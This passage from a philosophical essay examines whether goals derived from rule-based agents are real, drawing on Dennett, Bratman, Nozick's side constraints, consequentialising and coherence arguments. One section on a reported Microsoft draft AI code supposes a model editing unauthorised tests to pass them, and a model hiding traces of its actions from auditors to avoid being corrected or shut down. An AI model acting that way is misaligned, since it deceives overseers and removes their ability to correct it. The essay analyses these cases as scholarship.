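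A common complaint is that Dennett's standard is too easy to meet. He allowed that we can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, saying that it closes its switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that the room is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed the further condition that talk of wants must unify behaviour that nothing else unifies. An animal that seeks food meets this condition, because it does so in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases. A thermostat does not meet it, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything we might explain by its "wants".

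Under Bennett's condition, the verdict on the BO rational agent depends on who describes it. An outsider who sees the agent notify patients by letter, e-mail and telephone may find that only the goal "notified" connects these acts. The programmer doesn't need the goal to connect them, because a single line of the program, the obligation to notify patients of any sharing, already does so.

A harder case for Dennett is an agent that looks up each of its decisions in a table. Ned Block raised this kind of objection in 1981 by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. We could predict its replies by attributing beliefs and goals to it, but it does no reasoning. Dennett answered that nobody could build the table. A table covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million entries, which any laptop can store, but with 300 facts it would have more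 entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. So anything that behaves sensibly across so many situations must have a more compact internal organisation. This answer works for people, but a small agent like the clinic's could easily run on a table.

Dennett also accepted that two observers might attribute different beliefs and goals to the same person, make different mistakes and predict her equally well overall. He thought there might then be no further fact about which observer was right. This is hard to accept for a programmed agent, because its designer wrote a particular set of rules that anyone can check. Dennett could reply that the rules determine how the agent works, while its goals are a matter of what it reliably does. The disagreement is then partly about what "goal" means, but it also affects what someone who has only watched an agent can claim to know about it.

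### Goals as causes of choice

Dietrich and List argued that mental states are as real as the unobservable things in other sciences. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists detected electrons by the tracks they leave. Similarly, an economist whose only evidence is choices can still have a theory about the preferences and beliefs that produce them. In their view, Gul and Pesendorfer confused the evidence for a theory with its content.

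Their main argument starts from scientific practice. Scientists provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories have to assume, unless they have independent reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions all assume something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. Preferences motivate actions and beliefs represent the world, and playing such a role is at least a sign of being a mental state. So if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that people really have preferences and beliefs, even if economic models simplify them.

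Dietrich and List use Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest to show why this matters in practice. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, she takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, she takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since she chooses the medium apple over the small one in the first case and the small over the medium in the second. She may be following a rule against taking the biggest apple, or she may want her host's approval. Dietrich and List hold that there is a fact about which explanation is correct, and that we should look for further evidence to find it.

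A behaviourist can reply that this further evidence may itself consist of choices. For example, if the guest takes the large apple when nobody is looking, she was probably after approval. But Dietrich and List also allow other evidence, such as what she truthfully reports about her reasons, and it would be odd to insist that her report is only about which apples she would take.

Meacham and Weisberg were much more cautious about inferring inner states from a representation theorem. They point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but there is no teller inside. Their main example is a version of Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg understand as dispositions to act, do not change. Holmes now wants to put Irene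 Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do so, but he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it uses only his preferences.

One might object that a desire that never moves Holmes to act is not a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an additional claim about how minds work and needs its own support.

In software, it is easy to check whether an agent's as-if goals match the goals stored inside it. Suppose the clinic's agent stores its obligations with privacy above diagnosis, but a bug makes it read the top two in the wrong order. It uploads the records and sends notices, so its as-if goals are "notified" and "diagnosis", even though its stored ranking favours privacy. A programmer who reasons only from its choices will look in its memory for a ranking that puts diagnosis above privacy, and may never find the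 bug.

One could avoid the problem by defining "goal" as whatever we derive from the agent's decision. Meacham and Weisberg considered this move for beliefs and utilities and thought it a hollow victory. Defining goals this way protects the as-if claim, but we could no longer infer anything that depends on goals in the ordinary sense, such as that the agent will look for another way to notify patients if the e-mail fails. To infer that, we need to know how the agent works or what it does in other cases.

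Meacham and Weisberg also doubted that people behave as expected utility theory requires. Many people would drive across town to save ten dollars on 50 dollars' worth of groceries, but not on a computer priced at 2,295 dollars. Psychologists have models that fit such behaviour better, including prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. This is compatible with Dietrich and List's argument, which is about the best theories, whichever they turn out to be, but it means we should not expect to find the utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in anyone's head.

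### The same preferences with different beliefs

Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that even perfectly consistent preferences do not determine what is going on inside an agent. Suppose someone ranks her options by expected utility, using probabilities *p*. Zynda gave her another set of belief values:

$$b(A) = 9\,p(A) + 1$$

The values of *b* run from 1, for what the agent is certain is false, to 10, for what she is certain is true. They are not probabilities, since they don't run from 0 to 1 or add up as probabilities do. If rain has a probability of 0.6, *b* is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. These add up to 11, but *b* is 10 for "it will either rain or not", because she is certain of that.

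If she put these values into the usual formula, she would sometimes choose differently. For the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, having it has utility 5 in any weather and getting wet has utility 0. Suppose being dry and unencumbered has utility 12. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so she should take it. With *b* in place of *p*, taking it would score 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 = 55 and leaving it 4.6 × 12 = 55.2, so she would leave it.

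But another rule goes with the new values. She subtracts 1 from each belief value before multiplying it by the utility:

$$V = \sum_i \bigl(b(s_i) - 1\bigr)\,u_i$$

Here $s_i$ are the possible states of the world and $u_i$ the utilities of an option in those states. Under *V*, taking the umbrella scores 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45, and leaving it scores 3.6 × 12 = 43.2. Every option's score is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking never changes. Her preferences therefore fit the description that she has probabilities and maximises expected utility, but also the description that her beliefs are not probabilities and she maximises *V*. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only if we assume that she maximises expected utility.

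The obvious reply is that *p* and *b* are the same beliefs on different scales. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda himself proposed that all representations of the same preferences differ only in notation, and that only what they share is real. On this view, it is a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely they think it is.

Meacham and Weisberg thought this gives up too much. They constructed another function, 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0, 0.5 and 8. The order is the same, but the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 is now 15 times the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, instead of three times. If only the order is real, neither comparison of the gaps is correct. Yet the size of such gaps seems to explain how readily people choose. You would stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 without hesitation if the alternative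 were to bet that George W. Bush is an alien, but you might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is.

One could reasonably treat Zynda's formula as a change of scale, because it preserves the proportions between gaps, and Meacham and Weisberg's as a different state of mind, because it does not. Edward Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* expands on Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations mean the same thing.

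We can redescribe goals in the same way. The clinic's agent has the goals "notified" and "diagnosis", and its rule is to pick a feasible decision that it expects to achieve both. Suppose it instead has a list of things to prevent, "not notified" and "no diagnosis", and picks a feasible decision whose expected consequences rule out both. Its choices are the same, and the difference seems to be one of wording.

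The difference is more than wording if the agent has no list of either kind and instead adds up weights for its unmet obligations. This agent makes the same choices as one that works from stored goals, but when the clinic abolishes an obligation and deletes its weight, it will adjust, while the agent with stored goals may not. So we can't tell from a choice which goals an agent has inside unless we also know the procedure that uses them.

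### Goals as commitments

People do not keep weighing their options after they have made a decision. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), took this as a reason to treat intentions as states of their own rather than combinations of beliefs and desires. An intention is a commitment, so someone who intends to catch the 8.20 train works out how to get to the station and turns down a breakfast meeting that would make her miss it. She does not reconsider taking the train each time she learns something new about the buses.

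Suppose two clinics each have an agent with the same rules, and each agent must choose between two diagnostic services, North and South. Their lowest-ranked obligation is to use the cheaper service. North charges $40 per patient and South charges $42, so both agents choose North. Anyone who derives goals from these decisions gets the same goals for both agents.

Before either agent has uploaded anything, South lowers its price to 39 dollars. One agent compares the services again and switches. The other has settled on North and doesn't reconsider over a dollar, though it would if South's price fell to 10. On Bratman's account, only the agent that keeps to its choice had an intention to use North, a difference that the original decision didn't show.

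Bratman argued that we should judge the general habit of not reconsidering, rather than each occasion separately. On this view, staying with North can be rational even though South is now cheaper. Reconsidering takes time, and other plans may depend on the original choice. For example, the clinic may have arranged for North's staff to be available on Tuesday. An agent that reopened every decision whenever a price changed could lose more than it saved, even if each switch looked like an improvement.

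A revealed preference theorist can describe the difference without mentioning commitment, by adding the later choices to the pattern and saying that the committed agent acts as if switching cost it five dollars. But an agent that really deducted five dollars for switching would compare the prices every time they changed, while the committed agent might not look at South's new price unless something prompted it to. The two agents may make the same choices for months but do different amounts of computation. The as-if description will not help a designer find out why her agent overlooked a better offer.

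Dastani and van der Torre's theory allows only a crude kind of commitment. If the designer adds the choice of North to the agent's initial decision, every later decision has to include it, even if South offers its service free. If she leaves it out, the agent reconsiders from scratch each time. Bratman's intentions lie between these extremes. BOID's stable agents come closer to such intentions, but the designer still has to specify what should make the agents reconsider.

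### What goals add to an agent that already has rules

In most of this dispute, theorists start from an agent's choices and try to infer what is inside the agent. Dastani and van der Torre instead start by specifying what is inside the BO rational agent, namely belief rules, obligation rules and a priority order. Dietrich and List's argument therefore applies first to the rules, because the theory has to assume them and they play the roles of believing and motivating. The goals can be defined from the rules and a decision, so accepting the goals doesn't commit us to anything further.

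The goals also come too late to be causes. To derive them, we need the decision, and the agent has already made it by then. They can help to cause a decision only if a program generates them beforehand. Compare three programs that all choose to upload the records and send notices:

- Program A compares every decision by its unreached obligations and never computes any goals.
- Program B decides in the same way as program A, then derives the goals "notified" and "diagnosis" and writes them in a log.
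- Program C generates these goals first, stores them and plans to reach them.

Program C is the only one in which the stored goal "notified" affects whether the notices are sent. If that goal were deleted wherever it is stored, program A would not change, because it doesn't store it. Program B's log would become incomplete, but the program would send the notices as before. Program C might stop sending them, because its remaining goal is "diagnosis" and uploading is enough to get a diagnosis.

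A revealed preference theorist would say that all three programs have the same goals as long as they make the same choices. Dennett could agree, but he also thought that once the intentional stance works for something, we should try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. Someone who thinks of goals as causes would say that programs A and B have obligation rules that cause their actions, while program C also has goals.

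One could object that this test takes "inner state" too literally. Dietrich and List deny that psychology reduces to brain processes, so they would not require a goal to be a separate item in memory. A state counts as a goal if it plays the right role, however the program stores it. By that standard, the obligation to notify patients of any sharing is something like the goal "notified" in program A. Without this rule, nothing would make the program send notices. But the rule still differs from the goal. It applies only if the agent shares the records and remains in the program when nothing has been shared, while the goal exists only after a decision that fulfils the rule.

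The goals therefore add to the rules by describing which results the agent is securing in one situation, given the facts and its decision. A patient who asks why she received a notice may find this more helpful than a ranked list of obligations.

The theorem also does not show that any particular agent contains the rules. A designer who wrote them into a program knows they are there, but someone who uses the theory to describe an employee only supposes that the employee has them. The employee may decide by habit, or by copying a colleague, and still choose as the rules require. We can therefore ask whether her obligations, as well as her goals, describe her conduct or something inside her.

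## The view that obligations are not goals

Even if the employee keeps her obligations in mind and acts on them, she may regard them as limits on what she does rather than results she is trying to achieve. Several philosophers and economists have thought that this difference matters, and that describing an obligation as one more goal to maximise leaves something out.

### Limits on action

Robert Nozick drew the contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who cares about rights could make it her goal that people violate them as little as possible. Or she could treat rights as side constraints, which limit what she may do in pursuit of any goal, including that one. The two views conflict when she can prevent many violations by committing one herself. In Nozick's example, a crime has enraged a mob that is about to rampage through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing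 a man he knows to be innocent. If his goal is to minimise violations, he should punish the man, but a side constraint forbids it.

The theory made of belief rules and obligation rules can express either view. Suppose a sheriff can hang an innocent man (*h*) or refuse. He believes that a mob will go home if he hangs the man and will kill five people if he refuses, so his belief rules are *h* ⇒ ¬*riot* and ¬*h* ⇒ *riot*. He has one obligation about his own act, ⊤ ⇒ ¬*h*, and one about the state of the world, ⊤ ⇒ ¬*riot*. Hanging the man leaves the first unreached, and refusing leaves the second unreached. Refusing is therefore optimal if the obligation about his own act ranks higher, and hanging the man is optimal if the other one does.

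Neither rule depends on the number of victims. To make the sheriff minimise killings, we can replace the rule about the riot with five rules, which require that fewer than one innocent person is killed, fewer than two, and so on up to fewer than five. If he hangs the man, one person dies, and only the rule "fewer than one" is unreached. If he refuses, five people die and all five rules are unreached. With these rules alone, hanging is better however we rank them, because refusing leaves the same rule unreached and four others as well. If we then rank the rule against hanging above them, the sheriff refuses again, however many rules we add for a larger mob.

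Nozick noted in a footnote that one could turn a side constraint into a goal by giving infinite negative weight to "my violating someone's rights", but he dismissed such devices as "gimmicky". A large finite weight would be enough here, as it was for the clinic's rules, but the resulting ranking would reproduce only Nozick's verdict and not his reason for it. He based side constraints on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. On this view, the sheriff should not add up the innocent man's right with other people's rights at all, even if he gives it a very large weight.

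A defender of the theory can answer that it was never meant to supply reasons. Whoever wrote the rule ⊤ ⇒ ¬*h* and decided where to rank it may have done so for Nozick's reason.

She would also have to explain why, if violating rights is so bad, it is rational to refuse to commit one violation when committing it would prevent five others. Nozick raised this question himself, and Samuel Scheffler pressed it in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Philosophers still disagree about whether defenders of side constraints have a good answer.

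### One violation now or several later

Many people who accept side constraints think the sheriff may not hang an innocent man today even to stop *himself* from hanging five tomorrow. This view is hard to state in a theory that leaves out time.

If a single variable *h* stands for "hangs an innocent man", the rule against doing so is either met or unmet. Hanging one innocent man today and hanging five tomorrow both leave it unmet, so the two courses tie. Once the sheriff has decided to hang one, the rule gives him no reason to spare the next.

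The designer could instead write a separate variable and rule for each man on each day. The sheriff would then settle today's and tomorrow's hangings together, and his best decision would be to hang nobody. This is good advice, but it doesn't account for his expectation that he will give in to the mob tomorrow. The theory cannot represent this expectation, because it does not allow belief rules to have conclusions about the agent's own choices.

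This commits the theory to one side of an old dispute, which *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) lists under "procrastination" as one of fifteen challenges for logics of obligation. In the standard example, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a professor is the best person to review a book but, if he accepts, will never get round to writing the review. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he could accept and write it. Actualists think he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write it. A BO rational agent reasons like a possibilist about anything it treats as its own choice.

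Sometimes the later violation is no longer up to the agent. Frances Kamm discussed a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he now kills someone else. The five deaths no longer depend on any later choice of his, so the designer can make them a world parameter and rank the rules as she did for the sheriff and the mob. The designer could treat the sheriff's weakness in the same way, as a fact about tomorrow that he can influence only by what he does today. But tomorrow the hangings will be his choice again, and she will have to rewrite the problem. No fixed list of rules in the theory means "never now, whatever happens later", because "now" refers to a different time at each decision.

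One could account for time by ranking whole histories instead of single decisions. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos describe a system as a tree of possible states. Each path through the tree is one way events could go. Each obligation has a deadline, so one can count how often an agent violates it along a path. Every obligation also has a creditor, the party that wants the agent to comply. A rational creditor prefers a path with fewer violations of the obligation to one with more.

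Paths let us state the sheriff's choice between one hanging today and five tomorrow. But by this count, the creditor should prefer that the sheriff hang the one man today, which side constraints were supposed to rule out. To get a side constraint, we would have to rerank paths at every step, comparing violations at the next step before any later ones.

### A preference the chooser need not have

Economists met a similar difficulty in describing people who follow social norms. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen imagined arriving at a garden party and seeing which chair is the most comfortable. You would be delighted if the host made you sit in it, but if you have to choose for yourself, you take another chair because it would be rude to rush for the best one. You may still be maximising something, but it has to depend on what Sen called comprehensive outcomes, which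 include how you came to have the chair as well as which chair you get.

Sen also considered people who limit themselves by first ruling out some of the options on the menu and then choosing the one they like best from the rest. One can always represent such people as maximising by using a ranking for each menu that places every option they permit themselves above every option they do not, and otherwise keeps their real order of preference.

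Suppose the dinner guest who chooses the medium apple from three and the small apple from two likes bigger apples better but won't take the biggest. The constructed ranking is medium, small, large for three apples and small, medium for two. She picks the top-ranked apple in both cases, but the first ranking puts the large apple last, even though she would enjoy it most. Sen accepted that the construction works as mathematics but denied that it tells us enough about what the person is doing, since she need not actually rank the apples that way.

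The rule-based theory handles the guest better than a ranking of apples does, because its rules stay the same when the menu changes. She might have three rules, in order of priority: not to take the biggest apple, to take the large one, and to take at least the medium one. The last two are desires, which Dastani and van der Torre treat just like obligations. With three apples, taking the medium one is optimal because it leaves only her desire for the large one unreached. With two apples, the medium one is the biggest, and taking it would break the highest rule, so she takes the small one.

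However, the theorem turns her choice from three apples into two positive goals, "not the biggest" and "at least the medium one". The first is a limit she puts up with and the second is something she wants, but they have the same form. She would gladly drop the first goal if the host said that nobody minds who takes the biggest apple, but she would be sorry to drop the second. A designer could label every goal with its source, but the theorem's goal set would not include the labels.

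Oren and colleagues would say that the first goal may not be hers. They hold that an obligation expresses the creditor's preference, and that the agent bound by it may have no interest in complying. In their example, a student wants to keep a library book for the two weeks a project will take, but the library wants it back after one. If avoiding a fine matters most to the student but nobody is obliged to collect it, the system has two equilibria, and the student returns the book on time in only one of them. If the library can oblige a finance office to collect the fine, only that one remains.

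"Book returned" is the library's goal, though an observer who saw the student return the book could say that the student acts as if it were the student's own. The student is trying to avoid the fine, and will keep the book if the finance office closes. A BO rational agent needs no such pressure, because its designer has already made the obligations count in its decisions. People need some further motive to adopt an obligation as a goal, such as fear of a penalty or, as Oren and colleagues also suggest, concern for the creditor.

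### Recasting obligations as rankings of outcomes

The opposing view is that the contrast between obligations and goals makes no difference to what anyone ought to do. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argued that any plausible moral theory can be recast as an instruction to bring about the best available outcome. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" the theory. Whatever the theory counts for or against an act, we count for or against the outcome that contains the act. For example, if a theory forbids a sheriff to hang an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five people, we rank the outcome in which the sheriff hangs the man below the one in which the mob kills the five.

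This ranking applies only to the sheriff's choices. Portmore thought this was worth accepting in order to combine common moral verdicts with the attractive idea that it cannot be wrong to bring about the outcome one has most reason to want. Dreier concluded that the important division among moral theories is between those that give everyone the same ranking and those that give each person a different one.

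Mark Schroeder objected in 2007 that we have no everyday understanding of the value such a ranking is supposed to measure. The outcome in which the sheriff hangs the man is not worse *for* the sheriff in the way an illness is, since it may not harm him. It is also not worse overall, since fewer people die. If "worse relative to the sheriff" just means that he ought not to bring it about, the ranking cannot explain why he ought not to.

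Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argued that some theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. Brown took consequentialism to mean maximising the good, with one ranking for everyone, and divided this into three conditions. The first, agent neutrality, requires that everyone use the same ranking. The second rules out moral dilemmas, situations in which every available option is wrong. The third, dominance, requires roughly that verdicts about different sets of options fit together as if they came from a single ranking. A theory that breaks any of these conditions is not a form of consequentialism, however we redescribe it.

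The rule-based theory satisfies the condition about dilemmas whenever the agent has a feasible decision, because at least one feasible decision is always optimal. It also gives consistent verdicts. Which obligations a decision leaves unreached depends only on its expected consequences, which include the decision itself. So once the obligation rules and their order are fixed, every possible set of expected consequences has a fixed place in the ranking, whatever the facts are and whatever other decisions are available. If "outcome" includes the agent's own acts and means what the agent expects rather than what actually happens, Dastani and van der Torre's theory already ranks outcomes and doesn't need to be recast.

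Whether the ranking of outcomes is agent-neutral depends on the rules. Suppose the sheriff and his deputy each have a highest-ranked rule against hanging an innocent man with their own hands. The sheriff's rules rank an outcome in which only the deputy hangs an innocent man above one in which only the sheriff does. The deputy's rules rank them the other way round, so no single ranking can serve both men. If the designer gave both the sheriff's list, the deputy would have to hang an innocent man himself when that was the only way to stop the sheriff from hanging one.

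Two agents with side constraints form a consequentialist system by Dreier and Portmore's standard but not by Brown's, though each agent maximises something. Both standards are compatible with the 2002 claim, which is about one agent and its own rules. Since the recast theory agrees with the original about every act, the claim cannot settle whether the sheriff refuses because he ranks outcomes in this way or because he thinks the man's life is not his to trade. Nozick's disagreement was also about such reasons.

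### Keeping a duty from applying

One of two difficulties with the theorem itself arises from conditional duties. Such a duty can mean "see to it that, if *x*, then *y*", which an agent can satisfy by preventing *x*, or "if *x*, see to it that *y*", which applies only once *x* holds and gives the agent no reason to prevent *x*. Philosophers call these the wide-scope and narrow-scope readings. Dastani and van der Torre's explanation of a rule matches the narrow reading, but they compare decisions as if every rule had the wide one, because they treat preventing an obligation's condition as being just as good as fulfilling the obligation.

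This gave the right answer for the pharmacy that refused vaccine it could not keep cold. Now suppose an agent schedules bridge inspections. It ought to report any defect it finds, and it ought to finish the day's work on time. It expects that inspecting one old bridge will reveal a defect, and that writing the report will make it late.

| Decision | Unreached obligations |
|---|---|
| Inspect and report | finish on time |
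| Inspect and do not report | report the defect |
| Do not inspect | none |

The best decision is not to inspect, whichever obligation ranks higher. The agent then breaches no obligation, but drivers keep using a dangerous bridge.

Describing the agent's goals reveals more here than listing its unreached obligations, since that list is empty. One of the agent's negative goals is "a defect comes to light", so the agent acts as if it were trying not to find out about defects.

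An agent can also escape an obligation by knowing too little. If the agent thinks the bridge may have a defect but has no belief rule to that effect, then even a decision to inspect creates no duty to report. So a designer who leaves gaps in the belief rules may unintentionally prevent obligations from applying.

The obvious reply is that the designer forgot a rule. If she adds ⊤ ⇒ *inspect*, and ranks it and the duty to report above finishing on time, the agent inspects the bridge and reports the defect. Legislators similarly require companies to carry out tests as well as disclose the results. But it would be wrong to add such a rule for every conditional duty. People ought to keep the promises they make, but nobody thinks they therefore have to make some. We want someone to find the defects, while we don't mind if there are no promises to keep. The rule *x* ⇒ *y* doesn't record this difference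 in purpose, so the designer has to consider each rule in turn and imagine how an agent might get round it.

Oren and colleagues treated conditional goals differently. In their example, an agent has the goal of not having its fingers broken, which becomes active whenever it is in danger of someone breaking them. If it faces five such dangers, it prefers to escape as many as possible unharmed, but it should not seek out danger in order to escape more often. They therefore compare two paths with respect to a goal only if the goal becomes active equally often on both.

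This prevents an agent from seeking out occasions to succeed and gives it no credit for avoiding them. Under this approach, the inspector's duty to report would provide no reason to avoid the inspection, and the pharmacy's duty to keep vaccine cold would provide no reason to refuse the delivery. For obligations, Oren and colleagues count violations, so they too treat avoidance and compliance alike. A student who never borrows a book has zero violations of the library's deadline, as does one who returns every book on time.

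### Goals that hide a violation

The other difficulty concerns obligations that apply only after a violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which there ought to be no dog, but there is one. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign.

The householder's best decision is to put up a sign. This leaves the rule against dogs unfulfilled, but she cannot change the fact that there is a dog. She fulfils the obligation to have a sign if there is a dog, so "sign" is derived as a positive goal. The rule about having no sign does not apply, so its condition, "there is no dog", is a negative goal. She therefore acts as if she wanted a sign and wanted to avoid being without a dog, even though her first obligation was not to have a dog.

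This is harmless while the dog is a fact, because no feasible decision could remove the dog, and a designer could delete any negative goal that the facts already guarantee. But it can do harm if a program stores the goals and the situation changes. Suppose a cousin offers to take the dog. A planner still using the old list will refuse, because accepting would violate one of the negative goals on it.

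Even without this reversal, a goal like "sign" or the clinic agent's "notified" looks like an achievement in its own right. A manager who reads that the clinic's agent aims to keep patients informed about their records may be pleased and not ask why the patients needed to be informed.

The goals leave out the unmet privacy obligation, and this matters because an obligation can remain after an agent rightly overrides it. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe a software agent whose owner has sent it to buy a book. Bad timing leaves it with three commitments: to pay Amazon 40 dollars, to pay 35 dollars for a winning eBay bid, and to buy a copy for 28 dollars through a broker called El Cheapo. The owner needs only one copy and has 50 dollars.

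The agent has a reason to choose each option. Paying Amazon avoids the 10-dollar penalty for cancelling that order. Choosing eBay follows the agent's norms, which rank public commitments first because losing one's public reputation does the most social harm. Buying through El Cheapo meets the owner's wish to spend as little as possible, since it costs 38 dollars including the cancellation fee, against 40 from Amazon and 45 from eBay.

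Suppose the agent follows its norms and pays for the eBay copy. If its obligations are just the three payments, its only goal is "eBay paid", which it has achieved. Yet it still has to cancel the Amazon order and pay the fee, and it owes El Cheapo at least a message. These two sellers appear in the set of unreached obligations but not in the goal set. The designer could add rules for what to do about each broken commitment, and the theorem would turn these into goals such as "order cancelled". The agent would then make amends, but only in ways the designer had foreseen.

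A defender can point out that the theory already computes the unreached obligations, so a program could store them next to the goals. Anyone who read "notified" would then also read "privacy obligation not met". This seems to be the right answer for a designer, and it takes almost no extra work. But a defender who gives it concedes that the goals alone are an incomplete account of the agent's relation to its obligations. Pigozzi and van der Torre make the same criticism of traditional deontic logic, which represents the obligations that hold in a given situation but not the norms they come from. They want the theory to centre on norms rather than preferences or ideals. Dastani and van der Torre's agent does have explicit norms, and loses them only if it discards them after generating its goals.

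### A task that the model should fail

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models, and part of it reads like a list of side constraints. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model that could complete a task only by breaking a rule in the code should fail the task. Suppose someone asks a model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the only way it can find is to edit the tests, which it isn't authorized to do. Under the draft, the model should leave the program unfixed.

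In the rule-based theory, this means ranking the rule "stay within your authority" above "finish the task", even if a thousand people are waiting for the program. Failing the task is then optimal, and the goals derived from that decision include staying within the agent's authority but don't include finishing the task.

The draft also addresses the problem of evasion. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. This duty is conditional, so a model could avoid ever having to meet it by making sure that nobody had a reason to intervene. The easiest way to do that would be to hide traces of its actions from human auditors. Microsoft forbids this in a separate rule, just as the designer added a duty to inspect the bridge.

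Other parts of the draft are closer to the view that obligations are goals for an agent to weigh. Help Net Security reports that, outside the absolute constraints, models should balance the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing legitimate requests, and respond in proportion to how likely and how severe the harm is. An agent that reasons this way is comparing expected results, so a sufficiently useful answer can outweigh a small risk.

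Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that models are to consider any violation of the code a failure. A developer could implement this by discarding every plan that contains a violation, or by giving the model 10 points for a finished task and taking away 12 for each violation. Neither model would edit the tests just to finish the task. But if editing them now would prevent two later violations, the second model would do it, because it would lose 12 points instead of 24. The draft's instruction to fail the task agrees with Nozick's view, and only the first model would act on that view in both cases.

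## Whether the as-if claim rules out any behaviour

We could say that the model that discards every plan containing a violation and the model that loses points for violations both act as if they maximise something. But this description is informative only if some possible agent would not fit it, and every agent fits if we may choose the goals after watching the agent.

### A value of 1 for whatever the agent does

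Take any agent and write down its policy, the list of what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. Then define a utility function that rewards the agent for following its own policy:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a utility function gives an agent one point for each step on which it follows its own policy. Over 100 steps the agent scores 100, while an agent that departs from the policy even once scores at most 99. The agent therefore maximises this utility function, whatever its policy is. Shah (2018) used this construction, which he credited to earlier work, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to argue that saying an agent "maximises expected utility" does not by itself rule out any behaviour.

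The construction needs a small change if some actions end the run. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the third step, which gives it a score of 3. It could score 99 by staying on at that step and following the policy at the other 99 steps. We can prevent this by giving the robot 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy.

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Both maximise some utility function, but neither seems to want anything. We therefore can't conclude that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense just because a utility function fits its behaviour.

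This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem does exclude some preferences, but most of its axioms are about lotteries, and an observer who sees only which history an agent chose learns nothing about how it ranks lotteries. She can always put the chosen history at the top of a ranking. The theorem excludes more if utility may depend only on the state of the world at one time. Shah saw no reason to assume that an agent's utility function has this form. Sen's party guest would not have a utility function of this form, because she cares how she came to have the best chair.

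We can do the same with obligation rules. Suppose the clinic's agent uploads the records and decides not to send notices. If we give it the rules ⊤ ⇒ *u* and ⊤ ⇒ ¬*i*, its decision leaves no rule unreached and is therefore optimal. Even an agent that never decides whether to upload fits the as-if claim if we attach an impossible duty to each choice, as with the hiker who had neither rope nor map.

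### Losing what one wants

Shah was responding to the argument that a sufficiently capable AI agent will not throw away things it wants, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Yudkowsky defended the link between avoiding losses and maximising utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, which leaves her with the slice she would have had anyway and one penny less. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another available strategy (here, refusing every swap) does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

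Another of Yudkowsky's examples has no obvious cycle. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange.

1. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges and has 3 oranges.
2. She trades 1 orange for 2 apples and has 2 apples and 2 oranges.
3. She trades 1 orange for 3 apples and has 5 apples and 1 orange.

She could have kept her 8 apples and 1 orange by not trading. No fixed value for an orange explains both trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

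Yudkowsky wrote that if a hospital administrator saves as many lives as possible with a fixed budget, we can view him as putting a consistent price on a life, though he may never have thought of one. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

Each example specifies in advance what the person wants. Alice's trades are a mistake if she wants more fruit, but not if she enjoys trading and thinks the fun is worth three apples. In Grace's example of a harmless "money pump", a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up back home with less money, but she got the trip she wanted.

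Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thought Shah had conceded too much. On her view, the arguments do constrain behaviour when we combine them with the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. If Alice really wants fruit and understands the trades, she has a reason to stop making them. This seems right, but the argument then requires us to know what she wants from evidence other than those trades.

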